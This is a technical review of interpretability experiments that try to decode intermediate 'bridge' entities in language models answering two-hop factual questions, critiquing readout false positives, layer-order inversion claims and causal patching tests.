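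Pepper and colleagues show a chart in which the bridge entity appears only from a certain token on, as it should, because the model can't know that the query is about Plato before it reaches "Republic". But they align the queries at the first position where more than 0.1% of the texts name the bridge entity. With ten samples per layer, a single match is enough to cross this threshold, so the chart would look empty before that point even if the first matches were lucky. Aligning the queries at the end of the starting entity would be more informative. Any match before that point would be a false positive, so the existing texts could be used to estimate how often matches occur by chance.

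They also compared the adapter with linear probes, one per layer, that map a hidden state to a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. With ten attempts each, the probes found the bridge entity in 86% of queries and the adapter in 91%. This does not establish that Plato was already in the hidden state, even though a linear probe has no further layers in which to look up an author. "Plato" and "The Republic" are closely related and probably lie near each other in that space, so a probe that detected only the book could still have Plato among its ten attempts.

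### Recovery or inference

Training can raise the success rate by helping the decoder express an entity that the source run had computed, or by getting the decoder to name entities related to the one in the vector. For "The Republic", the second would mean recognising the book and adding its author.

The Wikipedia adapter's training data could well encourage this. The descriptions were supposed to identify each topic uniquely, with a specific detail if necessary, and the instructions give "the author of Die Lorelei" as a good label for Heinrich Heine. A natural label for "The Republic" would then be "Plato's dialogue on justice". An adapter trained on such labels would tend to produce Plato's name whenever it read a vector about the book, and the scoring rule would count this as finding the bridge entity.

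Pepper and colleagues argue that an adapter this small has little room to learn false patterns. Its 4,097 numbers can't store a list of books and their authors, but it doesn't need one. The researchers kept only queries where the frozen model could already identify the author, such as who wrote "The Republic", so $b$ only has to prompt the model to mention such facts. Insertion at layer 0 removes contamination, but it also makes inference easier by giving the decoder all 32 layers to look up the author.

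The gap between the two adapters fits both explanations. They have the same form and number of parameters, but the one trained on Wikipedia topics found the bridge entity in 91% of queries, and the one trained on sparse autoencoder directions found it in 66%. Pepper and colleagues suggest that naming a bridge entity is closer to the task of describing a topic. They noticed that the second adapter often just named the current token, probably because many of those directions stand for particular tokens. That would make it miss bridge entities that were there. But training on encyclopedia topics also provides more practice in linking works to people, so the first adapter may have inferred some bridge entities itself.

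In Li and colleagues' study of invented people, a larger trained decoder mostly gave the country that fitted the person's name, whatever the source model had learned. This is direct evidence that the decoder was inferring answers from the name. Their training changed the decoder's weights, so the result may not apply to a small adapter.

### Other trained readers

Other methods train the decoder, but tests of these methods on unstated intermediate steps are hard to find. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which builds on the earlier method LatentQA, trains a language model to answer questions about inserted vectors. Its decoding prompt contains the source layer's number, one placeholder per vector and a question. For two-hop queries, the question could cause a false positive. If the question is who performed the song, the prompt supplies the first relation, and the decoder can answer with only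 the song's title from the vector.

Training a decoder can also create new misses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned decoders of this kind that have blind spots for particular concepts, and separates whether a hidden state contains a concept from whether the decoder can put it into words. It reads only layer 18. The standard version in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reads a single layer, layer 24 of Qwen3 8B. Reading only one layer can miss a bridge entity that is easy to read at an earlier layer, and it can't show at which layer the entity first became decodable.

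A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but a description can identify a hidden state without listing what it contains. For example, "A query about the spouse of the performer of Imagine" might be enough for a good reconstruction, whether or not the hidden state includes Lennon. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this from a related decoder. Its descriptions identified the right hidden state from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same hidden states.

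### A test with held-out entities

One precaution is to remove the tested books, songs and creators from the adapter's training data, along with every label that mentions them. The adapter then can't practice on these entities directly, but the frozen model still contains the connections between them from its own training. The control tasks that Barez and colleagues recommend for probes don't address this problem either. They train a second probe on random labels to measure how much it can learn regardless of the hidden state. An adapter trained on random labels would do badly, but only because the frozen model's knowledge doesn't help predict them.

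The decisive test would add an adapter to the Sinatra test, in which the source model has learned a different performer for "Imagine" and the decoder has not. The experimenter would train the adapter on the original model, leaving out the test songs, their performers and the replacement performers. They would then run the test with and without the adapter, and count the original and replacement performers' names in the same number of texts each time.

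The adapter should raise the rate for Sinatra well above chance if it mainly recovers what the source run had computed, but if it mainly encourages inference, the rate for Lennon should rise instead. It could well do both, and the counts would show at least roughly how much each contributes.

If neither name becomes more common, the test provides little evidence, because fine-tuning may have changed the hidden states so much that the adapter no longer fits them. The experimenter should therefore check that the adapter can still describe ordinary topics from the copy's hidden states.

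## Inferring the order of the hops from layers

Misses and false positives also affect the layer at which an entity first appears decodable, which researchers use to infer the order of the hops. For example, if John Lennon becomes decodable at layer 9 and Yoko Ono at layer 16, that would suggest the model identified Lennon first and then used that result to identify Ono. Biran and colleagues reason roughly this way, although in three of their averages for correct cases, the answer entity comes before the bridge entity at the last token. Liu and colleagues argue that the inference fails for longer chains. They report that the answer can become decodable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, which they call layer-order inversion.

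### What the order can establish

Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model identifies Lennon at "Imagine" in layer 9, the last token, "is", can use that result from layer 10 onwards. If the hidden state at "is" already contained Ono after layer 5, the model can't have derived Ono from that result. An answer that really did form in an earlier layer than the bridge entity would therefore be strong evidence that the answer didn't depend on the bridge entity at "Imagine".

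Finding the hops in the expected order is weaker evidence. The model could retrieve Lennon in layer 9 because the title suggests him, and separately retrieve Ono in layer 16 through a memorised link to the song. Lennon would then come first without contributing to the answer.

Both inferences depend on knowing the layer at which the model worked out each entity, but a readout shows only the first layer at which the entity can be decoded. That layer can be too late if the readout misses the entity at first, or too early if it produces a false match. If the readout misses Lennon until layer 12 and produces Ono by chance at layer 5, the result looks like an inversion even if the model worked through the hops in the normal order.

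### One early match is enough

The first decodable layer is a minimum, so a single match at a low layer sets it, even if the next ten layers all fail. Suppose an entity is reliably readable from layer $L$ onwards, and each earlier layer has an independent probability $f$ of a false match. The probability that the readout finds the entity too early is then

$$1-(1-f)^{L-1},$$

and the average first decodable layer is

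$$\frac{1-(1-f)^{L}}{f}.$$

For an entity that is readable from layer 12, a false-match rate of 5% per layer gives $1-0.95^{11}$, or about 43%.

| False-match rate per layer | Found before layer 12 | Average first decodable layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11.4 |
| 5% | 43% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 69% | 7.2 |
| 20% | 91% | 4.7 |

A rate of 5% is easy to reach by chance. Biran and colleagues scored a 32-layer model with 96 texts per source layer, and with that many texts, one chance match in every 2,000 gives a rate of almost 5%. Generating more texts raises $f$ and makes the first decodable layer earlier.

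The calculation exaggerates the problem if false matches cluster in a few queries, as they probably do. In the extreme case, 5% of queries would match at every layer, and the rest would not match before layer 12. Only 5% of the results would then be wrong, and the average would fall to about 11.5. Requiring matches at several neighbouring layers would remove isolated false matches, but not clustered ones.

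### Chains of up to four facts

Liu and colleagues used MQuAKE, which has longer chains than most two-hop datasets. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built it to test whether editing one fact in a model also changes the answers that follow from it. They sampled chains from Wikidata using 37 relations and well-known entities, and had ChatGPT write three questions for each chain. One four-hop chain goes from Xbox Live to its developer Microsoft, its chief executive Satya Nadella, his birthplace Hyderabad, and the continent of Asia.

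Liu and colleagues ran GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on these questions. They used the Syria prompt to decode hidden states from the last token of the starting entity and the last token of the question, repeating each insertion three times. Their main results use the Correct group, where the model correctly answers both the chained question and every single-fact question.

The starting entity is a less suitable place to look for the first hop in the Xbox questions than in the Imagine query. In two of the three, "developer" comes after "Xbox Live", as in "the CEO of Xbox Live's developer". The hidden state at "Live" can't depend on later words, so if it contains Microsoft, the model has retrieved the company by association and not because the question asks for a developer. The model may then carry out the first hop at "developer", where Liu and colleagues didn't look.

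Random text from early layers can mention countries or cities that happen to be in the chain, so Liu and colleagues tried three filters:

- The global filter scores how similar each generated text is to the original question and removes the lowest-scoring texts across the whole dataset.
- The local filter does the same within each question, so every question keeps some texts.
- A minimum source layer excludes matches from the earliest layers.

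The similarity filters may keep the false matches that matter most. "Asia is a continent" is fairly similar to any question about continents, so a chance mention of Asia could easily pass the filters.

### The averages

The table gives the average first decodable layer without filtering, for the two entities that Liu and colleagues compare.

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the starting entity | Answer, at the last token |
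|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The answer comes before the first bridge entity in only one of the six rows, the one for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B. In GPT-J, it never does. On GPT-J's four-hop questions, the answer comes about four layers after the first bridge entity without filtering and about seven with either similarity filter, though this group has only 42 cases.

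The inversion in Llama 3 8B also shrinks with filtering. The answer leads by 1.37 layers in the unfiltered results, by 0.78 with the local filter (5.10 against 5.88) and by 0.17 with the global filter (5.76 against 5.93). The order stays the same in all three settings, as Liu and colleagues say, but 0.17 layers is a very small difference. Each average covers at most 275 cases, so if the first decodable layer has a standard deviation of three layers across questions, each average has a standard error of about 0.2 layers.

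They also write that the answer often appears as early as "bridge entities", including later ones in the chain. Without filtering, the answer to three-hop questions comes before the second bridge entity, by 0.2 layers in GPT-J and 2.8 in Llama 3 8B. With the local filter, it comes after that entity in both models. In Llama 3 8B, filtering moved the answer from layer 4.64 to 7.44, so the original figure seems to have depended heavily on texts with little connection to the question.

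At the last token alone, the reversal is larger and occurs in both models. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the first, second and third bridge entities become decodable at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1 on average, and the answer at 4.2. GPT-J shows the same order over a narrower range, from 13.0 to 9.5. The model could still be chaining the hops. It could work out Microsoft at an earlier token and never copy it to the last token, where it needs only a later entity or the answer. The early layer for the answer is harder to explain, because a four-hop answer should take longer to work out than a two-hop one, but in Llama 3 8B it appears about six layers sooner.

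### Individual questions

The averages for the two entities come from different sets of questions, so Liu and colleagues also compared the two layers question by question in Llama 3 8B. The answer appeared at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions.

These rates cover only questions where the readout found both entities, so they aren't shares of all correct answers. For example, if the readout had found both in half of the four-hop questions, Liu and colleagues would have observed an inversion in about 35% of all the four-hop questions. The selection also favours answers that are easy to match, including those that match by chance. The confidence intervals account for the limited number of questions but not for readout errors.

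The 37.2% figure for two hops is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' statement that they observe "no layer-order inversion in two-hop queries". The statement is true of the averages, where the bridge entity leads by more than five layers, but not of individual questions. If two-hop questions have no inversion, the 37.2% must come from readout errors, and we should expect a similar error rate for longer chains. The three-hop rate would then be only nine points above the error rate. If the inversions are real, they are common in two-hop questions, and Liu and colleagues can't explain earlier support for sequential hops by saying that researchers looked only at two-hop questions.

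False matches alone could produce rates of this size. Suppose the readout always finds the first bridge entity at layer 6, and the model works out the answer much later. An inversion then appears whenever the readout falsely matches the answer in at least one of layers 1 to 5. If the false-match rate per layer is $f$, this has probability $1-(1-f)^5$, which is 41% for a rate of 10% and 67% for 20%. These rates are hypothetical, and the calculation again treats layers as independent. But the results are close to the observed 37.2% and 69.8%, even though every question in the example follows the normal order.

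### Recall and extraction

To explain the inversions, Liu and colleagues propose that the MLP steps in early layers retrieve many possible entities at once, each with some probability, and that attention in later layers then strengthens the ones relevant to the answer. The model therefore wouldn't need to work through the chain one entity at a time. Their proposal extends an earlier account of how models retrieve single facts.

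They distinguish two routes for the retrieval. In vertical recall, the hidden state at one position triggers the recall of related facts as it passes through the layers, so "Xbox Live" might lead to Microsoft and then Nadella. In horizontal recall, the preceding words make an entity more likely, so "continent", "CEO" and "Xbox Live" together might suggest Asia before the model has identified Nadella. The two can reinforce each other. A shortcut occurs when horizontal recall finds the answer without any bridge entity.

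Part of their evidence is the share of texts that name each entity at each layer. At the starting entity, later entities in the chain are already named in early layers and become more common in deeper ones. At the last token, later entities are often easier to decode than earlier ones even in early layers, and the answer becomes much more common towards the last layers. In the Incorrect group, where the model gets each fact right but the chained question wrong, the answer is harder to decode at both positions.

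They also compare hidden states directly. At the starting entity, the chained question's hidden state gradually becomes less similar to that of the question about the first fact and more similar to those of questions about later facts. This comparison needs no decoding prompt, so the decoder can't have added the pattern. But a model that carried out the hops in order would also move from earlier facts to later ones, so the pattern doesn't favour their account over a sequential one.

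The account has some advantages over a strict sequence. It can explain why a model benefits from writing out its reasoning, since each entity it writes gives later tokens more context for recall. It also fits cases where a model answers a chained question correctly but gets one of the single facts wrong. However, it makes few precise predictions. If early layers retrieve many entities with varying probabilities, the entities could first become decodable in almost any order across the layers. This includes the normal order, which Liu and colleagues describe as the most probable path.

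In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues added noise to the computation. Noise at the last token had a strong effect in GPT-J but only a weak one in Llama 3 8B. This fits the account poorly, because Llama 3 8B is the model whose averages show the inversion. If its answers depended on early recall at the last token, noise there should have a strong effect. The strong effect in GPT-J doesn't show that the answer entity was responsible either, since noise also damages everything else in the hidden state. Liu and colleagues describe their claims about attention as mainly hypothesis-driven.

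### Sequential hops and a noisy readout

The inversions could also arise if models work through the hops in order but the readout assigns them to the wrong layers. Evidence that transformers can compute in this order comes from settings where common names and memorised links matter less. In the small transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts, the logit lens gives the bridge entity a high probability by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. After that layer, the probability of the answer starts to rise at the position of the second relation. Zhang and colleagues track probabilities across layers, so one lucky match can't determine the result.

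A model may also compute the later steps in order without leaving the earlier results readable in its hidden states. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a model that reasons through a series of hidden vectors instead of written steps. On a five-step task, the fourth intermediate result is readable with the logit lens early in the series, and the fifth only towards the end. The sixth and seventh results of a seven-step task follow the same pattern. This order is across successive vectors, not layers, but it shows why failing to find an early result doesn't imply that the model computed the later ones first.

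A readout with the same error rate for every question doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results, though. In the calculation above, the share of apparent inversions depends on the false-match rate and on where the readout finds the bridge entity. Neither has to change with the number of hops, yet the observed share of apparent inversions nearly doubles between two hops and four. Something must make the answers to longer questions easier to match at early layers.

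### Frequent answers

The way Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE offers a simple explanation. They allow only the last two hops of a chain to result in a country. Four-hop chains therefore often seem to end with a country or a fact about one, such as its capital, language or continent. Their three four-hop examples end in Asia, English and Washington, D.C., and their three-hop examples end in the United States, Bethlehem and Chestnut Hill.

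The decoder is far more likely to mention Asia by chance than Satya Nadella. The Syria prompt makes such accidental matches more likely because its worked examples describe things by place or nationality. If the scoring accepts a name anywhere in the text, a description of "an English actor" would count as finding the English language. Liu and colleagues worry about accidental matches mainly for bridge entities, but on four-hop questions, accidental matches to the answer may well be the bigger problem.

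Accuracy figures also suggest that the four-hop answers are easy to guess. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-J to write out its reasoning on questions whose single facts it could recall. It correctly answered 39.5% of two-hop questions, 31.1% of three-hop questions and 52.4% of four-hop questions. If every hop had the same independent chance of success, 39.5% on two hops would imply about 16% on four. The hops are surely not independent, but the higher accuracy on four-hop questions probably means that they have easier answers. Zhong and colleagues also counted a question as correct if GPT-J got any of its three wordings right, which raises accuracy most where a guess is likely to be right.

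The type of entity matters even when nothing matches by chance. Google PAIR notes in a guide to Patchscopes that the layer at which a model resolves a name varies between television programmes, people and countries, and also with the number of tokens in the name. In the Xbox chain, the first bridge entity is a company and the answer is a continent. A difference in their first decodable layers could therefore come from the types of entity rather than the order of the hops.

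Chance matches with frequent answers concern the readout, not what the model does, so they are compatible with sequential hops and also with recall and extraction. But if they explain the inversions, the main evidence against sequential hops disappears.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would hold the answer fixed and vary the number of hops. MQuAKE contains a two-hop question about the capital of Gordon Moore's country and a four-hop question about the capital of the country of the CEO of watchOS's developer. The answer to both is Washington, D.C. Washington should appear before the first bridge entity more often in the four-hop questions if longer chains cause inversions, but about equally often in both if the inversions come from frequent answers.

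Another test would search the existing texts for the wrong answers, as in the control for luck at "Imagine". For the Xbox question, the researchers would count how often the decoder names Asia at each layer, and compare this with the hidden states from other questions. The choice of comparison matters:

| Where Asia appears at early layers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| For almost any question | The decoder mentions Asia by chance |
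| For questions about continents, whatever the right answer | The model has registered that the answer is a continent |
| Mainly for questions whose answer is Asia | The hidden state has information about this particular answer |

Only the last result would challenge the sequential account. The middle one would fit Liu and colleagues' idea of recalling several candidates, but a model that has recalled Asia, Europe and Africa has not yet selected the answer, and that selection could still depend on Hyderabad.

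*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) uses a correction of this kind. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, and the researchers train a separate probe for each loop, layer, hop and token position. In one analysis, they measure how much of the variation between hidden states is explained by the current bridge entity and how much by the next. They then subtract what entity labels would explain if shuffled among chains with the same next relation. This removes any advantage that comes from knowing only what kind of entity should follow. A similar correction for Patchscopes would give the layer where Asia rises above its background rate, rather than the layer where it first appears.

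Researchers could test directly for sequential hops by supplying part of the chain. *Bridge Routing Heads* uses this comparison to find attention heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge entity but not when the question names it. The same design would work for layers. If the question names Satya Nadella instead of describing him through Xbox Live, the model can skip two of the four hops. If the model works through the hops in sequence, Asia should then appear at an earlier layer, while chance matches should remain about as common. Naming Nadella could also speed up recall from context, so this test is better at detecting chance matches than at deciding between the two accounts of the model.

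If Asia still came before Microsoft after these corrections, the cause could be a memorised link between Xbox Live and Asia, since Liu and colleagues do not filter out shortcuts. The inversion would then be real, but it would be weak evidence of how the model answers questions that require following the chain.

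## Testing whether the model uses the decoded step

To test whether the model uses its representation of John Lennon to answer "Yoko Ono", an experimenter has to change the run that produces the answer. Ideally, the experimenter would replace the representation of Lennon with one of Prince and change nothing else. If the model uses the bridge entity, it should then name Prince's spouse. Most experiments on two-hop queries are less precise, and some show only that the model could use the entity.

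### Blocking attention to the starting entity

The bluntest intervention is attention knockout, which stops one position from drawing on another. In each layer, attention gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j + m_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + m_k}},$$

where $s_j$ is a score computed by the model and the mask $m_j$ is normally 0. Biran and colleagues set the mask to $-\infty$ for "Imagine" when the model updates the last token, "is", so the weight becomes zero. They blocked seven neighbouring layers at a time, because earlier work had found that models spread this kind of transfer over several layers. If the model loses the right answer, they conclude that the blocked layers carry critical information.

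Since any route to the right answer has to use the song title, the informative part is which layers matter.

The published figures combine this test with two others. A case also counts if the bridge entity is the top token in the vocabulary projection of an update to the last token, or if a Patchscope finds the entity there.

| Model | Any signal, correct cases | Any signal, incorrect cases | Mean first layer, correct | Mean first layer, incorrect |
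|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 95% | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 82% | 71% | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 83% | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 94% | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 97% | 95% | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 94% | 94% | 11.2 | 9.3 |

The table doesn't separate the three signals, but we can work out a minimum for knockout and projection combined. In Llama 2 7B, the Patchscope found the bridge entity at the last token in 41% of correct cases, so knockout or projection must have given a signal in at least 45%. Across the six models, this minimum ranges from 22% to 48%, and the true share could be much higher.

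The comparison between correct and incorrect cases is less reliable. In correct cases, a knockout counts only if the model loses the right answer, while in incorrect cases any change to the generated text counts. The second criterion is easier to meet, so knockouts will tend to count in more layers, and the first of those layers will tend to be earlier. Biran and colleagues report that information generally moves to the last token earlier when the model fails, which holds for five of the six models. The difference in criteria might explain some or all of this pattern.

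Knockout also increases the attention on the remaining words, because the weights always sum to 1. If "Imagine" had a fifth of the attention, blocking it raises every other weight by 25%, which could change the answer by itself. Blocking a less relevant word, such as "of", would show how often the model fails just because its attention has been disturbed.

### Running a late result through earlier layers

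Back-patching tests Biran and colleagues' explanation that the model fails because it identifies Lennon too late. It works as follows:

1. Run a query that the model gets wrong, and save the hidden state at one position after a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same query again, and overwrite the hidden state at the same position after an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
3. Continue the run and let the model answer, always taking the most probable token.

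The vector passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. If these layers store the fact about Lennon's spouse, the model may now retrieve it. Biran and colleagues did this separately at the end of the starting entity and at the last token of the prompt. They counted a query as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer.

| Model | Possible layer pairs | Corrected at end of starting entity | Corrected at last token |
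|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

These results involve no decoding prompt, so they don't depend on whether Patchscopes are reliable. But they are the rates for the best pair, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the right answer. Because they searched hundreds of pairs, some successes could also be due to chance, as with the Patchscope scoring rule. The model knows both facts, and Yoko Ono may often have been its second or third choice, in which case many kinds of disturbance could make her its first.

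The obvious control is to insert a hidden state from an unrelated query, or a random vector of the same length, at the same positions and layer pairs. Biran and colleagues' main results don't include this control. They report that back-patching keeps 100% of the originally correct answers, but this only means that each answer stayed correct under at least one layer pair.

In Llama 2 13B, the vectors that succeed most often at the last token come from upper layers and are inserted at lower ones, which fits the idea that the model needed another pass through the layers that store the fact. At the starting entity, the most successful vectors come from lower layers. Biran and colleagues suggest that this gives the model a better chance of completing the first hop. However, if the model had identified the bridge entity too late, we might expect the useful vectors to come from later layers. The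 Patchscope also found the bridge entity slightly earlier in this model's incorrect cases than in its correct ones.

Liu and colleagues' account of recall and extraction would explain the corrections without a delayed second hop. Back-patching would let the model repeat both steps, which could raise Yoko Ono above the other candidate answers even if the second hop had never depended on identifying Lennon first.

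One way to compare the two explanations would be to back-patch single-fact questions that the model narrowly gets wrong, since these have no second hop that could come too late. If back-patching corrected about as many of them as it does multi-hop questions, the extra processing would probably be helping in a general way. Until someone runs these controls, back-patching shows that the model's own hidden states can be used to correct many wrong answers, but not why the model gave them.

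### Connecting the hops by hand

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried to correct two-hop failures, but they connected the hops manually. One of their queries for Vicuna 13B is "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They had the model process "the company that created Visual Basic Script" alone and saved the hidden state at the end. They then inserted this vector at the last token of "The current CEO of" and let the model generate up to 20 tokens. The procedure succeeds if the generated text contains "Satya Nadella".

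Of 1,104 possible queries, the experiment used the 46 for which Vicuna could state both facts separately. Rerouting gave the right answer for 50% of them, compared with 19.57% for an ordinary prompt and 35.71% for a prompt with "Let's think step by step".

The comparison heavily favours rerouting, which succeeds if any pair of source and insertion layers works. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so rerouting gets 1,600 attempts, while each prompt gets one. With the step-by-step prompt, the model also has to fit its reasoning and answer into 20 tokens, which is hardly enough for one sentence.

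The percentages also don't all fit the stated total of 46 queries. 50% is 23 queries and 19.57% is 9, but no whole number out of 46 gives 35.71%. It would fit 15 of 42, which suggests that the step-by-step result leaves out four queries. If so, the rate for all 46 could be from 33% to 41%.

The experiment, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues present as a proof of concept, shows that a vector from the end of the first phrase can replace a company name in the second. But the vector might contain only the product and the phrase "company that created", leaving the later layers to identify Microsoft and then Nadella. The experimenter also divides the query and provides the connection, so a success doesn't show that the model makes this connection when it reads the query normally.

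### Moving the bridge entity to another query

A more specific test moves the hidden state into another two-hop query and predicts exactly which new answer should appear. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, call this cross-query semantic patching. Suppose we took the hidden state at "Imagine" from the usual query and inserted it at "Purple Rain" in "The birthplace of the performer of Purple Rain is". The possible outcomes would have different meanings:

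| Answer after the transplant | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Minneapolis | The model still uses Prince |
| Yoko Ono | The vector brought the first query's answer with it |
| Liverpool | The vector brought Lennon, or enough information to identify him |
| Tokyo | The vector brought Yoko Ono, and the model gave her birthplace |

Ye and colleagues ran the test on small transformers trained from scratch. The main model has 8 layers and learned facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all represented by meaningless symbols so that familiar names couldn't affect the results. A query consists of a starting entity followed by two relations. The hidden state at the first relation can't already contain the answer, because it can't depend on the second relation, which comes later. In the English query, "spouse" comes before "Imagine", so the hidden state at "Imagine" could already contain the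 answer.

A transplant counted as successful only if the model gave exactly the predicted answer. Successes were concentrated at the first relation in the middle layers. The paper presents success rates as heat maps and gives no overall figure, so it is hard to judge how often the model depends on this information.

Early in training, the model memorised its training examples but couldn't answer new two-hop queries, and transplants almost never worked. Even then, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity from the hidden state at layer 5 in 92% of cases, for facts that also appeared inside training chains. The figure was 97% when Ye and colleagues inserted the hidden state into a random query and let the remaining layers process it.

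The bridge entity was therefore decodable long before the model could use it to answer new queries, probably because the model had also learned the single facts. A single-fact question has the same wording up to the first relation, where the model has to output the bridge entity, so the hidden state at that point is identical in both cases. The readout was probably decoding the answer to the single-fact question.

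Later in training, the model could answer new queries built from facts it had seen in chains, but not queries whose first fact it had seen only on its own. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference in decodability between the two kinds of first fact. This is roughly true when the remaining layers process the hidden state (99.9% for facts seen in chains and 98.6% for facts seen only on their own), but the direct logit lens gives 98.8% and 81.3%. The extra layers made a real difference between the hidden states hard to see, and Patchscopes carries the same risk.

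They also found the opposite mismatch in a variant of the training that left out the single facts that formed the chains. The model could at first name the bridge entities for these facts, but it gradually lost this ability while its two-hop accuracy kept rising. It was apparently using a representation that it couldn't directly turn into a name. So failing to decode Lennon doesn't rule out that the model uses a representation of him.

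Even if a transplant succeeds, the vector could contain the starting entity and the first relation, with later layers working out the bridge entity from them. The new answer would be the same. Ye and colleagues have some evidence against this. Once their model generalised, hidden states at the layer they studied became very similar across queries with the same bridge entity, even though the starting entities differed. This possibility would be harder to exclude for "Imagine" in a large model, because the title alone strongly suggests Lennon.

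### Replacing Texas with California

An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by replacing only the representation of the bridge entity with one from a context that has a different starting entity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The bridge entity is Texas.

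To find the model's representation of Texas, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million simpler units, called features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, grouped those related to Texas, and traced how they influence the output. They labelled and grouped the features before testing any intervention, which reduces the risk of choosing features because they give the desired result.

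The interventions then changed the original model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on features for naming a capital. The model then gave capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to completions that weren't capitals.
- Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which the researchers had found in the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

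We would expect the last result if the model looks up the capital of whichever state it has identified. Dallas is still in the prompt, so a model that relied entirely on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should have kept answering Austin. But Lindsey and colleagues also found such a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, so the model uses both even for this simple question.

The paper shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples are a biased sample. Some other replacements needed a stronger activation, mainly when the new entity wasn't a US state. Since the California features came from a prompt whose answer is Sacramento, they might also have encoded some of that answer.

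### Swaps on fifty queries

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) provides success rates for this kind of swap and addresses the problem of a smuggled answer. It uses the J-lens, which finds a direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. The first step is to measure how small changes to a hidden state affect final-layer hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over positions and 1,000 texts:

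$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors. Adding the vector for "spider" to a hidden state makes the model, on average, more likely to write "spider" at some point. Because the vector is an average, it doesn't come from the query under study.

To swap a spider for an ant, the researchers put the two vectors into a matrix $V = [v_{\text{spider}}\; v_{\text{ant}}]$ and calculate how much of each the hidden state contains, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. They then exchange the two amounts:

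$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

If $c$ is $(3, 0.5)$, the swap changes it to $(0.5, 3)$. Everything in the hidden state outside these two directions stays the same. The researchers apply the swap at every token position. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated this for 50 two-hop prompts, each with a randomly chosen replacement of the same type. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 13 or 14 percentage points. Chance would not produce such rates, because the model was choosing from its whole vocabulary rather than between two prepared options.

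The spider vector might contain a bit of "8", and the ant vector a bit of "6", so swapping them could change the answer directly. The researchers tested this by swapping the answers' own vectors in different ranges of layers and comparing where each swap takes effect. If the swap of intermediate concepts worked only by changing the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, it took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap (median over successful cases), which is good evidence that the model uses the spider to work out the number of legs.

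A swap also makes it less important to filter out shortcuts. Many documents probably mention spiders' webs and eight legs together, so this query would be a poor choice for a decoding study. But if the model answered only from that association, swapping the spider representation would leave the answer at 8.

In another experiment, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged hidden states from prompts that imply the concept through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into the part that a combination of 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce and the remainder, and swapped each part on 90 prompts.

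| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the concepts' names | 60% |
| The part that J-lens vectors can reproduce | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the first part held at its original value | 6% |

The first part usually accounts for only 10 to 15% of the variance in the representation, but it has most of the effect on the answer. These models therefore seem to rely heavily on a component that is easy to put into words when they answer two-hop queries, unlike the transformers that Ye and colleagues trained.

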